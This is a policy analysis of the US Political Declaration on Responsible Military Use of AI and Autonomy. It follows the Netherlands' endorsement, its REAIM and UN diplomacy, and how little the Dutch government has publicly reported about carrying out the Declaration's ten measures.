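# The Netherlands and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

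## What the Declaration asks of the states that endorse it

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a non-binding text on how armed forces should develop and use AI. The United States wrote it and released a first version on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands hosted. No other state publicly endorsed that version. A revised version followed in November 2023, and the Netherlands endorsed it that month, one of 45 governments that the U.S. State Department (2023) named alongside the United States in its launch statement. The revised Declaration is two pages long and contains ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" take, and six promises about what they "will" do.

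### A political promise, not a treaty

A political declaration is a public statement by governments of what they intend to do. States do not ratify it and no court enforces it, so a state can fail to honor its commitments without violating the law. The U.S. State Department (2023) described the February text as "non-legally binding guidelines describing best practices" in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense.

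Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is the closest thing to an official commentary on the November text. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. Their reading is favorable, since they wrote partly to promote the Declaration, but it is the best available guide to what the drafters meant. They say plainly that the Declaration neither changes the existing legal obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones.

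Although the Declaration is non-binding, the law already requires some of what it asks. One example is legal review, in which a state checks that a weapon or method of warfare would be lawful to use before adopting it. Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general, published an email on this point from the international lawyer Michael Schmitt in *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023). Schmitt wrote that states already have a legal duty to review their weapons, whether or not the weapons contain AI, and that commanders who bring a destructive AI system into battle already have a legal duty to understand how it is likely to behave there. He worried that governments would see the label "non-binding" and conclude that nothing under it binds them. A Dutch weapons review would be weak evidence that the Declaration changed anything, because the duty to carry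 one out is older than the Declaration.

### What counts as military AI

The Declaration's definitions are deliberately loose. AI "may be understood" as machines doing tasks that would normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns, predicting events or recommending a course of action. Autonomy is a spectrum and involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it.

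The Declaration's most important term is "military AI capabilities", which covers weapons, software that helps commanders decide, systems that combine intelligence data, and tools for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Steene and Jenks warn against reading it as a euphemism for autonomous weapons. The term is much broader than the scope of the long-running United Nations talks in Geneva, which deal only with lethal autonomous weapons.

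The same ten measures therefore apply to a payroll program and an armed drone. I suspect this explains much of their vagueness, including the repeated use of "appropriate", since few precise rules would make sense for both.

### The ten measures

Paragraph A is a general provision that military organisations should adopt the principles and put them into practice. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that endorsement creates work for the armed forces and the defence ministry, as well as being a political gesture.

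Under paragraph B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI within international law. International humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in armed conflict, matters most here. According to Steene and Jenks, training soldiers in that law and providing a channel for reporting violations would also count as appropriate steps. States should also "consider" how AI could help them protect civilians, a commitment that is easy to meet.

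Paragraph C concerns senior oversight of AI with "high-consequence applications", a phrase the drafters did not define. Steene and Jenks give the example of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it, with some exceptions. Paragraph C covers only development and deployment, so the provisions relevant to the moment of use are in paragraphs B, E and G.

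Under paragraph D, states should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" excludes deliberate preferences. For example, an army short of air defence officers might build a promotion tool that favours them, and Steene and Jenks would not count that as a fault. They defend the word "minimise" by arguing that no one can eliminate unintended bias completely.

Paragraph E has the least substance of the ten. Under it, relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy or use military AI. Steene and Jenks add that in armed conflict this care includes obeying the law of war, which soldiers were already required to do.

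Paragraph F covers auditability. If a system that recognises vehicles in drone footage keeps mistaking buses for troop carriers, an auditor should be able to find out why from the training data, design procedures and documentation. But the auditor has to come from the state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks say explicitly that nobody outside the defence establishment gains a right to inspect these materials, which excludes journalists, researchers and members of parliament.

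Under Paragraph G, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do. This is partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and follow its recommendation without thinking. For example, an operator might approve a strike because the screen shows "launcher", although the video beside it shows a lorry. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish that kind of error from errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. They also cite earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies, so buying better software does not remove the problem.

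It is less clear whether training reduces automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which is mildly encouraging for paragraph G, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. They also point to the opposite error, in which people reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the output and shot the aircraft down. Paragraph G names only automation bias, but training people in a system's capabilities as well as its limitations ought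 to help with both errors.

Under paragraph H, military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses. Under paragraph I, states should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Testers need a defined use to test against, so paragraph I depends on paragraph H. If a system goes on learning after delivery, states should also use monitoring or similar methods to detect any loss of safe behaviour. For example, a drone might pass its acceptance test but, after months of updates, stop keeping a safe distance from people.

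Finally, paragraph J covers safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets with automatic monitoring and self-destruct systems, which react faster than a person at a console. The safeguard may therefore itself be autonomous, and how strict it should be depends on how severe the failure would be.

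### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February text had twelve practices, and the November version has ten. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, Kahn (2024) fairly describes the November version as a consolidation with some additions and removals, but the wording changed in more places than the drop in number suggests.

| February 2023 practice | November 2023 | Difference |
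|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal compliance | B | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; new sentence on protecting civilians |
| 2. Human control over nuclear weapons decisions | None | No counterpart |
| 3. Senior oversight | C | "All" disappeared; "effectively and appropriately" is new |
| 4. Adopt, publish and implement principles | A | "Publish" disappeared |
| 5. Appropriate care, including human judgment | E | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" disappeared |
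| 6. Unintended bias | D | "Deliberate" became "proactive" |
| 7. Auditability | F | "Transparent" is new; so is the limit to defence personnel |
| 8. Training | G | Automation bias is new |
| 9. Well-defined uses | H | Same wording |
| 10. Testing and monitoring | I | Monitoring became one possible method |
| 11. Detecting failures and deactivating systems | J | Design requirements became examples of safeguards |
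| 12. Continued discussions, including on exports | Closing promises | Exports disappeared |

The largest loss from the February 2023 text was its passage on nuclear weapons, which said states should maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using them. The November version omitted it, so a state that endorsed the Declaration that month promised nothing in it about nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many of the governments signing on did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, records almost identical words in the outcome document of the 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and a US restatement of the principle in May 2026.

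Depp considers the other changes either improvements or "exceedingly minor". I think that is right for automation bias and transparency, but it is too generous to the rest. The February version called for engineers to build military AI so that people could switch it off, whereas paragraph J lists an off switch as one example of a suitable safeguard. The revision also dropped the phrase about human judgment, although the opening paragraph still contains a "responsible human chain of command and control" and paragraph G still refers to "context-informed judgments". The revision kept the commitment to continued discussions, which Depp says it abandoned, but moved it to the closing list, where the verb is "will" instead of "should". It did drop the request to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI.

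### The six promises

The Declaration closes with a list of things that endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the ten measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make public their commitment and "release appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures;
- support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
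- promote the measures, refine them and add new ones where they see fit;
- engage the rest of the world, including in other forums.

The opening promise turns every "should" in the ten measures into a "will" on paper, but it leaves their qualifiers in place, so a state that promises to take appropriate steps still decides for itself which steps are appropriate.

The promise to release information matters most for checking whether a government has kept its word. It seems to have been new in November. Two news summaries of the February text, MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* and Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, list a public commitment among its closing pledges but no reporting on implementation. So the revision replaced the request to publish principles with a promise to report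 on practice. That could be an improvement, because reporting on practice demands more of a state than publishing principles.

The promise to release "appropriate" information is loosely defined. It sets no deadline, so a state can stay silent indefinitely without breaching it. It also sets no format, so a government could go through all ten measures in turn or publish a page of general remarks, and claim either way to have kept its promise. No outside body reviews what states release, and they face no sanction if they release nothing. The word "appropriate" has an obvious justification, since no ministry will publish the weak points of its weapons. But a reader who finds nothing about the testing of a particular system, for example, cannot tell whether the ministry is protecting a secret or never did the tests.

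The U.S. State Department told Breaking Defense that the United States had committed to all the February practices and had published policies describing how it was implementing them. It added that states should back their public commitments "with action". These answers suggest that published policy would be a reasonable minimum, though a policy does not prove what soldiers and engineers do. The United States also planned regular meetings of endorsing states from early 2024. Steene and Jenks describe these as a place to share best practices and lessons learned, which is not the same as inspection.

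### Too weak, or a first step?

Most of the criticism dates from February 2023. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the text banned nothing, not even systems that target people, and set no limits on where, for how long or with how much force an autonomous weapon may operate. It also noted that the United States had already accepted, in a joint proposal at the UN, that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. The Arms Control Association, a nongovernmental group in Washington, was milder in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). *Debate About Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Suresh, 2023) quotes the association's senior fellow Michael Klare as saying that any state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and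 "then violate them with impunity". The November revision added neither prohibitions nor enforcement, so these objections still apply.

Dunlap objected from the other side, arguing that the United States should not accept restrictions that the law does not require, because they could hamper commanders facing an enemy that has AI and no such scruples. His objection makes sense only if a non-binding text can restrain armies in practice, which Klare doubts.

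The Declaration's defenders do not claim that it is enough. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, replied to both sets of critics. He argued that treaty talks had stalled, that shared norms do not rule out a later treaty, and that widely accepted norms could become its blueprint. He answered Dunlap that a weapon with unintended behaviour is a bad weapon anyway. The State Department also argued against negotiating a treaty at that point, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. That argument is less persuasive coming from the United States, since Depp himself names it, Russia and China as the three states that had stymied the talks.

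Kahn's defence is the most developed. She treats the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, which rivals use to share information so that they are less likely to misread each other. She argues that such measures worked during the Cold War because they accumulated, citing the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the advance notice of large troop movements agreed in 1975. I find the comparison useful, though it does not entirely favour the Declaration. By Kahn's own account, those measures dealt with narrowly defined problems. A government could see whether notice of a troop movement had arrived, but it is much harder to observe whether another state is exercising "appropriate care". Kahn accepts that the Declaration cannot be the only step, and says that one of the most pressing tasks left to the states that endorsed it is to find a way to measure progress on its principles.

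## When the Netherlands endorsed, and its own diplomacy alongside the US text

The Netherlands endorsed the Declaration between 1 and 13 November 2023, judging by two American lists. On 1 November, the White House named the 31 states that had joined the United States. The list did not include the Netherlands or South Korea, which had co-hosted the summit where Washington first presented the text. Both countries are among the 45 in the U.S. State Department's launch statement. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, dates that statement to 13 November.

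Fourteen governments joined between the two lists, including Austria, Greece, Lithuania and Türkiye. The AGORA policy database entry, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), dates the revised text to 9 November. That does not narrow down when the Dutch joined, because 31 governments had already joined by then.

The Dutch government does not seem to have announced the endorsement, published its exact date or explained why it was not on the first list. Thirteen other governments joined in the same interval, so the delay alone is not a sign of reluctance. By contrast, two Australian ministers spoke publicly about their country's endorsement, as reported in Defence Connect's *Australia joins declaration on responsible artificial intelligence development*.

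Endorsing states promise to make their commitment public, but the Declaration does not specify how. The US State Department has publicly named the Netherlands as an endorser. In December 2025, two Dutch ministers also listed the Declaration among their country's partnerships in a letter to parliament, a formal written report to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2025). This probably meets the promise.

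### Two texts from one summit

On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence hosted the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part. Government representatives agreed on a Call to Action, which the Dutch government presented as a way to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda. On the second day, the American under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins launched the separate US text (Corder, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, Associated Press).

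The hosts say the Call to Action grew out of eighteen months of consultation with governments from every region and talks with companies, academics and civil society groups. The two ministers gave this account in a letter to parliament of 23 June 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). The US Declaration drew on American policy. Steene and Jenks trace its paragraph D, on unintended bias, to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and they note that it closely resembles a NATO principle. Paragraph D therefore added little to what NATO already expected of the Netherlands on bias.

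The two texts also attracted different states. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) counted 60 states behind the Call to Action, while the ministers wrote of "more than 50" in June. The United States and China both backed it, and the ministers called them the most important players in the field. A Reuters story from 2026, in Dawn, leaves China out of the 2023 text, but the Dutch hosts kept the list and are the more reliable source. China was not among the 45 states that joined the US text in November. According to Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, analysts saw China as more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options.

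The Call to Action was less detailed than the US text. It asked states to keep talking, fund research, train staff and write national strategies for military AI. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported that the signatories also committed to act in line with their "international legal obligations". The US text, with its twelve practices, was closer to a list of what such a national strategy should contain. A government could endorse the Call to Action without changing how it built or bought any system, which may be why China could join.

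### What the ministers told parliament

The ministers do not mention the US text in their letter of June 2023. They report on the Call to Action, South Korea's offer to host the next summit and a new Global Commission that would advise on rules for military AI. They also promise to keep talking to countries that had not yet joined and to pay for regional workshops for officials, run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Their stated aim is international agreement on norms, based on existing law.

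The civil servants who prepared the letter also left the US text out of their list of the summit's main results, in an internal memo to the minister dated 21 April 2023 and later released as the Dutch Foreign Ministry's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023). The omission shows that the ministers did not count the US text among the results of their summit, but it is not evidence of opposition. The letter was about what the Dutch summit had achieved, and in June 2023 no other state had publicly endorsed the American proposal.

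The civil servants also wrote in the memo that binding agreements on autonomous weapons or other military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. That helps explain why the Dutch government put so much work into a modest text that the United States and China could both accept.

In their June 2023 letter, the ministers told parliament that the defence ministry already had its own data science and AI strategy. The strategy therefore predates the November endorsement and cannot be a result of it, however well it matches the ten measures.

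### The Declaration after its launch

The number of endorsing states kept rising in 2024, but more slowly. In January, 51 states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, said he was proud that the list went beyond "the usual suspects". By the end of the year the number had reached 58, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

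The endorsing states first met in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then and the meeting had 161 participants from 60 countries, so some came from states that had not endorsed it. Participants planned to divide further work among three groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain as chairs.

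Palayer and Bruun describe what each group took on:

- "AI assurance" covers defined uses, testing, safeguards against errors and human override, which corresponds to paragraphs H, I and J of the Declaration.
- "Accountability" covers training and auditable documentation, or paragraphs F and G.
- "Oversight" covers legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias, or paragraphs B, C and D.

Together the groups cover eight of the ten measures, leaving out the general duty to adopt the principles and the vague one to take "appropriate care". A larger omission is that no group had the task of working out what states should publish about implementation, although every state had promised to release such information.

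The Netherlands chaired none of the groups. It may have joined one or more, but neither Akin nor Palayer and Bruun list the members. They do not list the countries at the March meeting either, so Dutch attendance is likely but unconfirmed. Palayer and Bruun also cite an October 2024 UN event about the Declaration, titled "Delivering concrete solutions", but mention no second plenary that year.

The Declaration's standing since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 is less clear. Dutch ministers still treated it as an active partnership in December 2025 and gave no hint that the US had withdrawn. But the Declaration has no treaty body or secretariat and depends on its sponsor to call meetings and press states that fall behind, so it could fade without anyone cancelling it. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), a speech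 for the UN in October 2025, stressed US leadership in AI and the adoption of "secure and resilient" AI by the armed forces, under Trump's AI Action Plan. The clearest evidence of a change in US policy is how the US voted on the texts that the Dutch were sponsoring.

### Seoul and the United Nations

South Korea held the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands among the co-hosts. It produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding list of 20 actions. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) called its guidelines more practical than those of the year before. The new guidelines included appropriate human involvement and the ability to understand, explain and trace what a military AI system produces. The Dutch-backed process had moved closer in substance to the Declaration.

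It had also lost China's support, as China attended but did not sign. The United States was among the endorsing countries, which number 63 according to Palayer and Bruun and 61 according to the Dutch ministers.

The Dutch and the South Koreans then took the subject to the United Nations. Their resolution was the first UN resolution on military AI as a whole, according to the Dutch government's *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024). It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which had their own forum. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 6 November 2024. According to Bos (2024), in *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army*, 165 countries were in favour, including the United States. In the vote of 24 December, 159 states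 supported it, Russia and North Korea opposed it and five abstained.

According to Palayer and Bruun's summary, Russia objected partly to the process. It said the resolution would split discussions across too many forums and reflected the views of a group that had not included everyone. The second complaint has some basis, since the Netherlands and South Korea had built the resolution on a summit from which the hosts had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

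A year later the two sponsors introduced a second resolution, which proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate said that some states were ready to move quickly and others were still working out a national approach, according to a United Nations transcript. This time the United States voted against the resolution, alongside Russia, in the First Committee on 6 November 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States also delivered a statement to explain its opposition. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

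Within a year, the United States had gone from supporting a Dutch resolution on military AI to opposing its successor. The two votes are not perfectly comparable, because the proposed talks were new.

The United States also voted against a separate resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons, as did the nuclear-armed United Kingdom and France. The United States had included human control in its February 2023 text and restated the principle in May 2026, so its vote looks like an objection to the resolution or the forum rather than to human control itself.

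The Geneva talks went ahead. In July 2026, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury 2026) described the UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI.

The Global Commission, which the Dutch foreign minister had launched in 2023, finished its work in the meantime. Its experts, who came from several countries and sectors, published *Responsible by Design* on 23 September 2025, with recommendations for governments, armed forces and the AI industry. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented the report to the UN General Assembly. Because the commissioners were independent, their advice does not bind the Netherlands.

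Separately from the US declaration, Dutch diplomats chaired the long-running Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026, 128 states at the talks accepted a text by consensus, though The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) notes that it is non-binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that a review conference agreed in November to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, which fell well short of the binding ban many states wanted.

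### A Coruña, without the United States

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states there, 35 signed the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. The United States and China did not (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). The list of endorsing states has since grown to 45, including the Netherlands but still not the United States or China (Spanish Foreign Ministry, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026).

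Of those 45 states, 34 were also among the 45 that had joined the Declaration at its launch in November 2023. Most of the United States' original partners therefore endorsed a newer text on the same subject that the United States did not endorse.

Reuters offered two explanations for the low turnout. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Both are plausible, and Afina's also fits the earlier history, because China signed the vague text of 2023 but not the more practical one of 2024. In Dawn's version of the story, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting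 themselves while rivals advance quickly.

*Pathways to Action* covers much of the same ground as the Declaration, often in more detail.

| Subject | Declaration, 2023 | *Pathways to Action*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Users and those who approve use understand what a system can and cannot do | Adds a structured training phase before operational use |
| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous", within well-defined uses | Adds certification where appropriate, in proportion to benefits and risks |
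| Records | Defence personnel can audit methods, data and documentation | Adds audit trails, incident reports and lessons learned |
| Responsible officials | Senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | Encourages a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
| Information | States "will" release appropriate information on implementation | Invites states to share appropriate information on policies and oversight, voluntarily |

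The overlap makes it harder to tell what the Declaration has achieved. If the Dutch armed forces introduce audit trails in 2027, they might be following the American text, the Spanish one, NATO's principles, the Global Commission's advice or their own engineers. If Dutch practice matches the ten measures, that would show that the Netherlands is keeping its commitments, but not that it acted because of the Declaration.

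The exception is reporting, where the Declaration's promise is firmer, at least on paper, than REAIM's. *Pathways to Action* treats information-sharing as a voluntary way to build confidence between states, subject to national security.

*De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the Dutch government's international AI strategy of July 2026, does not mention the Declaration. It names REAIM and the United Nations as the government's channels for norms on military AI, in coordination with the EU and NATO where relevant. The government also plans to concentrate on a limited number of coalitions and to check multilateral initiatives for overlap. A twelve-page strategy cannot list everything, and omitting the Declaration does not amount to withdrawing from it, so the promises of November 2023 still stand.

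## What the Dutch government has reported about implementation

The Dutch government has named the Declaration in at least two official documents since endorsing it, but neither is a report on implementation. Ministers and diplomats have said much more about responsible military AI in general, without connecting it to the Declaration. Most of the evidence on the ten measures comes from those statements.

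### Two short mentions

The earlier mention is in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *National contribution to SG report* (2025), a four-page submission to the United Nations, dated 7 April 2025, that responds to the 2024 UN resolution. It covers the two REAIM texts that the Netherlands supported, then records in one sentence that the Netherlands has endorsed the Declaration. It goes on to give Dutch views on human control, testing and training, but does not present any of them as a way of carrying out the Declaration. The Secretary-General had asked about opportunities and risks, not progress, so this omission proves little about whether the Netherlands has implemented the Declaration.

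The later mention is in the Dutch defence ministry's letter to parliament of 15 December 2025, *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025). In it, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs reported what they had done in response to parliament's request, a year earlier, that the government keep leading the international dialogue on military AI. Under "other initiatives", they wrote that the defence ministry had joined the Declaration (whose title they gave without the word "Military") and the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of like-minded countries. They said the Netherlands uses both to exchange knowledge and explore cooperation, and that this strengthens its technology and its transatlantic ties.

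The ministers described the Declaration as a group the Netherlands belongs to, which is odd because the text consists mostly of measures to carry out. Their description fits the promise to continue discussions but none of the ten measures. Elsewhere in the letter, they reported that the defence ministry was studying how to implement the Global Commission's recommendations for armed forces. They announced no such study for the Declaration, even though the Netherlands had endorsed it and had only received the Commission's advice.

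Three days earlier, the cabinet had sent parliament another letter on AI, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025). Its passage on military AI covers NATO and the Partnership for Defense but omits the Declaration, even though the same foreign minister signed both letters. Ministers also omitted the Declaration from written answers to parliament in March and May 2026, a letter on defence digitalisation in June, and the international AI strategy in July. They did not refer to a separate implementation report in any of these documents. The Netherlands may have reported privately to other endorsing states, but it had promised to release information publicly.

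### A question in parliament

On 28 January 2026, two parliamentary committees debated the December letter with the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans. The letter was one of three documents on the agenda, and cyber defence took up most of the debate. According to the transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), the Christian Democrat MP Van Lanschot asked how the ministry monitors its use of AI and tests it against humanitarian law. This is close to asking how the Netherlands is carrying out paragraphs B and I of the Declaration, which cover legal compliance and testing.

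Brekelmans did not answer directly. He said that no international legislation dealt specifically with military AI, that the general provisions of humanitarian law applied to it, and that states had no specific agreement on what they found acceptable. He wanted common frameworks so that governments could hold each other to account, provided these frameworks did not leave the Netherlands behind its adversaries. In his follow-up, Van Lanschot asked about a possible treaty and did not return to monitoring.

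Brekelmans was right about the law, but the Netherlands and dozens of other states had endorsed ten measures, and six weeks earlier he had signed a letter that mentioned the Declaration. Discussing even two or three of the measures would have been an easy way to keep the promise to release information.

### What the ministry planned in 2023

The Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, dated May 2023, is the most detailed Dutch account of how the armed forces should handle AI. It predates the Dutch endorsement of the Declaration. The ministry sent the strategy to parliament on 8 June 2023 and, in its *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023), called it the first of its kind.

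The strategy is frank about how far the ministry still had to go. It had not yet embedded roles and responsibilities for working with AI in the organisation. It managed data differently in different places, lacked suitable technology, and still had work to do on legal and ethical frameworks that someone could check. Several of its plans match the ten measures closely:

- a set of norms for auditing algorithms, and guidelines for documenting how an algorithm works, which choices its makers made and how staff use it;
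- a system for verification, validation and accreditation, with continuous checks on AI inside operational systems;
- courses for commanders and staff at all levels, covering the technology, its military effects and the legal and ethical dilemmas;
- a process for analysing users' reports of malfunctions or unwanted effects.

The strategy also states that people remain responsible for setting the goals of autonomous systems and the legal and ethical limits within which those systems work.

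Outsiders cannot easily find out what became of these plans. The ministry drew up a roadmap with milestones but left it out of the published strategy, saying it was under constant development. Without the milestones, a member of parliament cannot tell whether the audit norms are late, finished or abandoned.

Testing is the only area where later statements give some idea of progress, and they are not encouraging. In May 2026, three years after the strategy, ministers answered questions from two MPs about military AI (the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026)). They said that the ministry would take technical measures to validate the outputs of AI models before using them in operations, for example by running them in a simulation first. But they also said that the ministry was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI for safe use, so it can hardly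 have had a complete system for doing so. The ministry has not missed its own deadline, because the 2023 strategy runs until 2027.

### Later reports of policy, research and safeguards

In March 2026, an MP asked how the Netherlands could compete with China and the United States without tying itself to stricter ethical rules than theirs. The new defence minister and state secretary (a junior minister) replied in *Antwoorden op vragen gesteld tijdens begrotingsbehandeling Defensie 2026* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk, 2026) that the ministry builds legal and ethical frameworks into the design of AI from the start. They argued that this avoids later delays and allows the ministry to show that it complies with laws, rules and agreements. They also reported that a new compliance office gives an overview of the requirements from the start of a project and helps speed up the process. They did not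 explain how the ministry monitors AI once it is in use, which Van Lanschot had asked about in January.

The December 2025 letter also reports that the Netherlands presented a blueprint to help defence organisations put responsible AI policy into practice, at a March 2025 conference of the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR. This is close to the work called for in paragraph A. The ministers did not describe the blueprint's contents or say whether their own ministry had adopted it.

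The government also reported that the ministry planned to expand the data science centre at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which trains Dutch officers. The academy's military science faculty was taking part in two international projects on how international law applies to military AI in armed conflict, and a separate research group, ELSA Lab Defense, was studying human control and liability. This research does not show how many operators have received training or what they learned, though it may eventually improve how the armed forces use AI.

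The most concrete rules appear in a letter of 29 June 2026 on software that helps commanders make decisions, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). The Dutch armed forces use software from Palantir, an American data analysis company, and expect the core of a European alternative to be operational by mid-2028. In the meantime, three safeguards are in force:

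- Only Palantir employees who have Dutch nationality and the required security screening may access the network.
- All data stays under Dutch control, in the ministry's own private cloud.
- Palantir staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as usage statistics.

The state secretary presented these safeguards as the way to use Palantir responsibly. They protect Dutch control over data and limit dependence on a foreign supplier. The Declaration's measures would instead have a state test whether the software gives good advice, train officers to notice when it does not, and keep records that an auditor could use. The letter does not mention these steps, but its subject was dependence on Palantir, so the ministry may well take all three.

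In July 2026, the Dutch government added a plan to research the conditions for responsible military AI with like-minded countries, research institutes and companies. It also promised parliament a written progress report on its international AI strategy every two years. The report could cover the Declaration, but the strategy does not require this.

### The reports against the ten measures

The table matches the clearest Dutch statements to the measures. An empty cell means ministers reported no specific step in these documents.

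| Measure | What the Dutch reported | Who and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | Support for NATO's principles on responsible AI | Ministers to the Tweede Kamer, May 2026 | Statement of principle |
| B. Legal compliance | International law applies in full to military AI | Ministers to the Tweede Kamer, May 2026 | Rule in force |
| B. Legal compliance | Legal and ethical frameworks are part of design from the start | Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk, March 2026 | Described as current practice; no rule cited |
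| C. Senior oversight | | | |
| D. Unintended bias | | | |
| E. Appropriate care | Humans keep judgment and control suited to the context, and remain responsible | Kingdom of the Netherlands, April 2025 | Statement of principle |
| F. Auditability | Norms for auditing algorithms; guidelines for documenting them | Ministerie van Defensie, May 2023 | Plan |
| G. Training | AI in military education and further training | Ministerie van Defensie, May 2023 | Plan |
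| H. Well-defined uses | States must assess whether an AI application suits a specific context of use | Kingdom of the Netherlands, April 2025 | Statement of principle |
| I. Testing | A verification, validation and accreditation system | Ministerie van Defensie, May 2023 | Plan |
| I. Testing | Validation of model outputs before operational use | Ministers to the Tweede Kamer, May 2026 | Plan |
| J. Safeguards against failure | A process for analysing reports of malfunctions and unwanted effects | Ministerie van Defensie, May 2023 | Plan |

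International law is the only rule in the table that is in force, and it bound the Netherlands long before 2023. The table has no entry for legal reviews of weapons because ministers did not describe how the country carries them out. The ministry may since have turned some of its 2023 plans into rules without making this public, in which case the table still lists them as plans.

The rows for senior oversight and bias are empty. The compliance office and the chief data officers mentioned in the 2023 strategy come closest to senior oversight, but nothing indicates that either brings senior officials into decisions about high-consequence AI. The Dutch told the UN that biased data could make it harder to assign responsibility, and that discriminatory outputs could lead a state to break international law, but they didn't report any step to reduce bias.

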